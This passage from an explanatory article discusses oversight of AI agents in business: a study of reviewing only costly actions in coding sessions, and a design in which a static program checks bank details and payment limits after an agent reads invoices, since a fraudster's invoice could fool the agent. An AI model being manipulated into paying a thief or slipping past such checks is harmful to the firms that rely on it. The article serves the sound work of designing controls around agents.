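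Firms can't ask a person to confirm every action, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Xu and colleagues suggest asking only when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the check. They applied this to 1,000 real coding sessions, using their own rules to estimate losses. Reviewing 19 per cent of the sessions reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases to about $3,100. Stopping every action of a dangerous type meant intervening in 26 per cent of sessions and left that average at about $5,000. The advantage of choosing by cost depends on the loss estimates, which no insurer has yet compared with real claims.

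### Where a static tool remains the better choice

If nearly 60 per cent of firms use even their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based work, some of them may not need an agent. A static program can calculate pay, apply a 30-day limit or match an invoice number the same way every time, and its owner can test it once per version. An agent's flexibility is worth paying for only if the work contains enough exceptions. In Das and Aryan's article, Vineet Moroney of the software firm Xoriant says that error rates stay contained when a process allows only one output for each input. The rates are at least predictable, but predictable software can still be wrong for years, as Horizon was.

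A static tool is also better for the last step of a large, irreversible action. An agent may be useful for preparing a payment, but it doesn't need the power to send one. The same division suits decisions about refunds and other compensation, as well as credit, where a lender has to treat similar applicants alike and explain a refusal. A fixed rule or frozen model can still be unfair, but investigators can rerun an application and get the same answer.

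A static tool is harder to justify when the inputs vary too much for anyone to write rules, or when fraudsters change their methods faster than staff can update it. It is harder still to justify if all its exceptions go to employees who have no time to read them. Most businesses have both kinds of work within a single process, so they can divide it.

An agent could read a supplier's invoice, find the order it belongs to and ask the supplier about a missing number. A static program would then compare the bank details with an approved list, enforce a limit on the total paid to each supplier, and pass anything unusual to a person. If a thief sent a convincing invoice with a new account number, the agent might accept it, but the program wouldn't send the money. An honest supplier that had changed banks would have to wait a day or two for someone to call and check.
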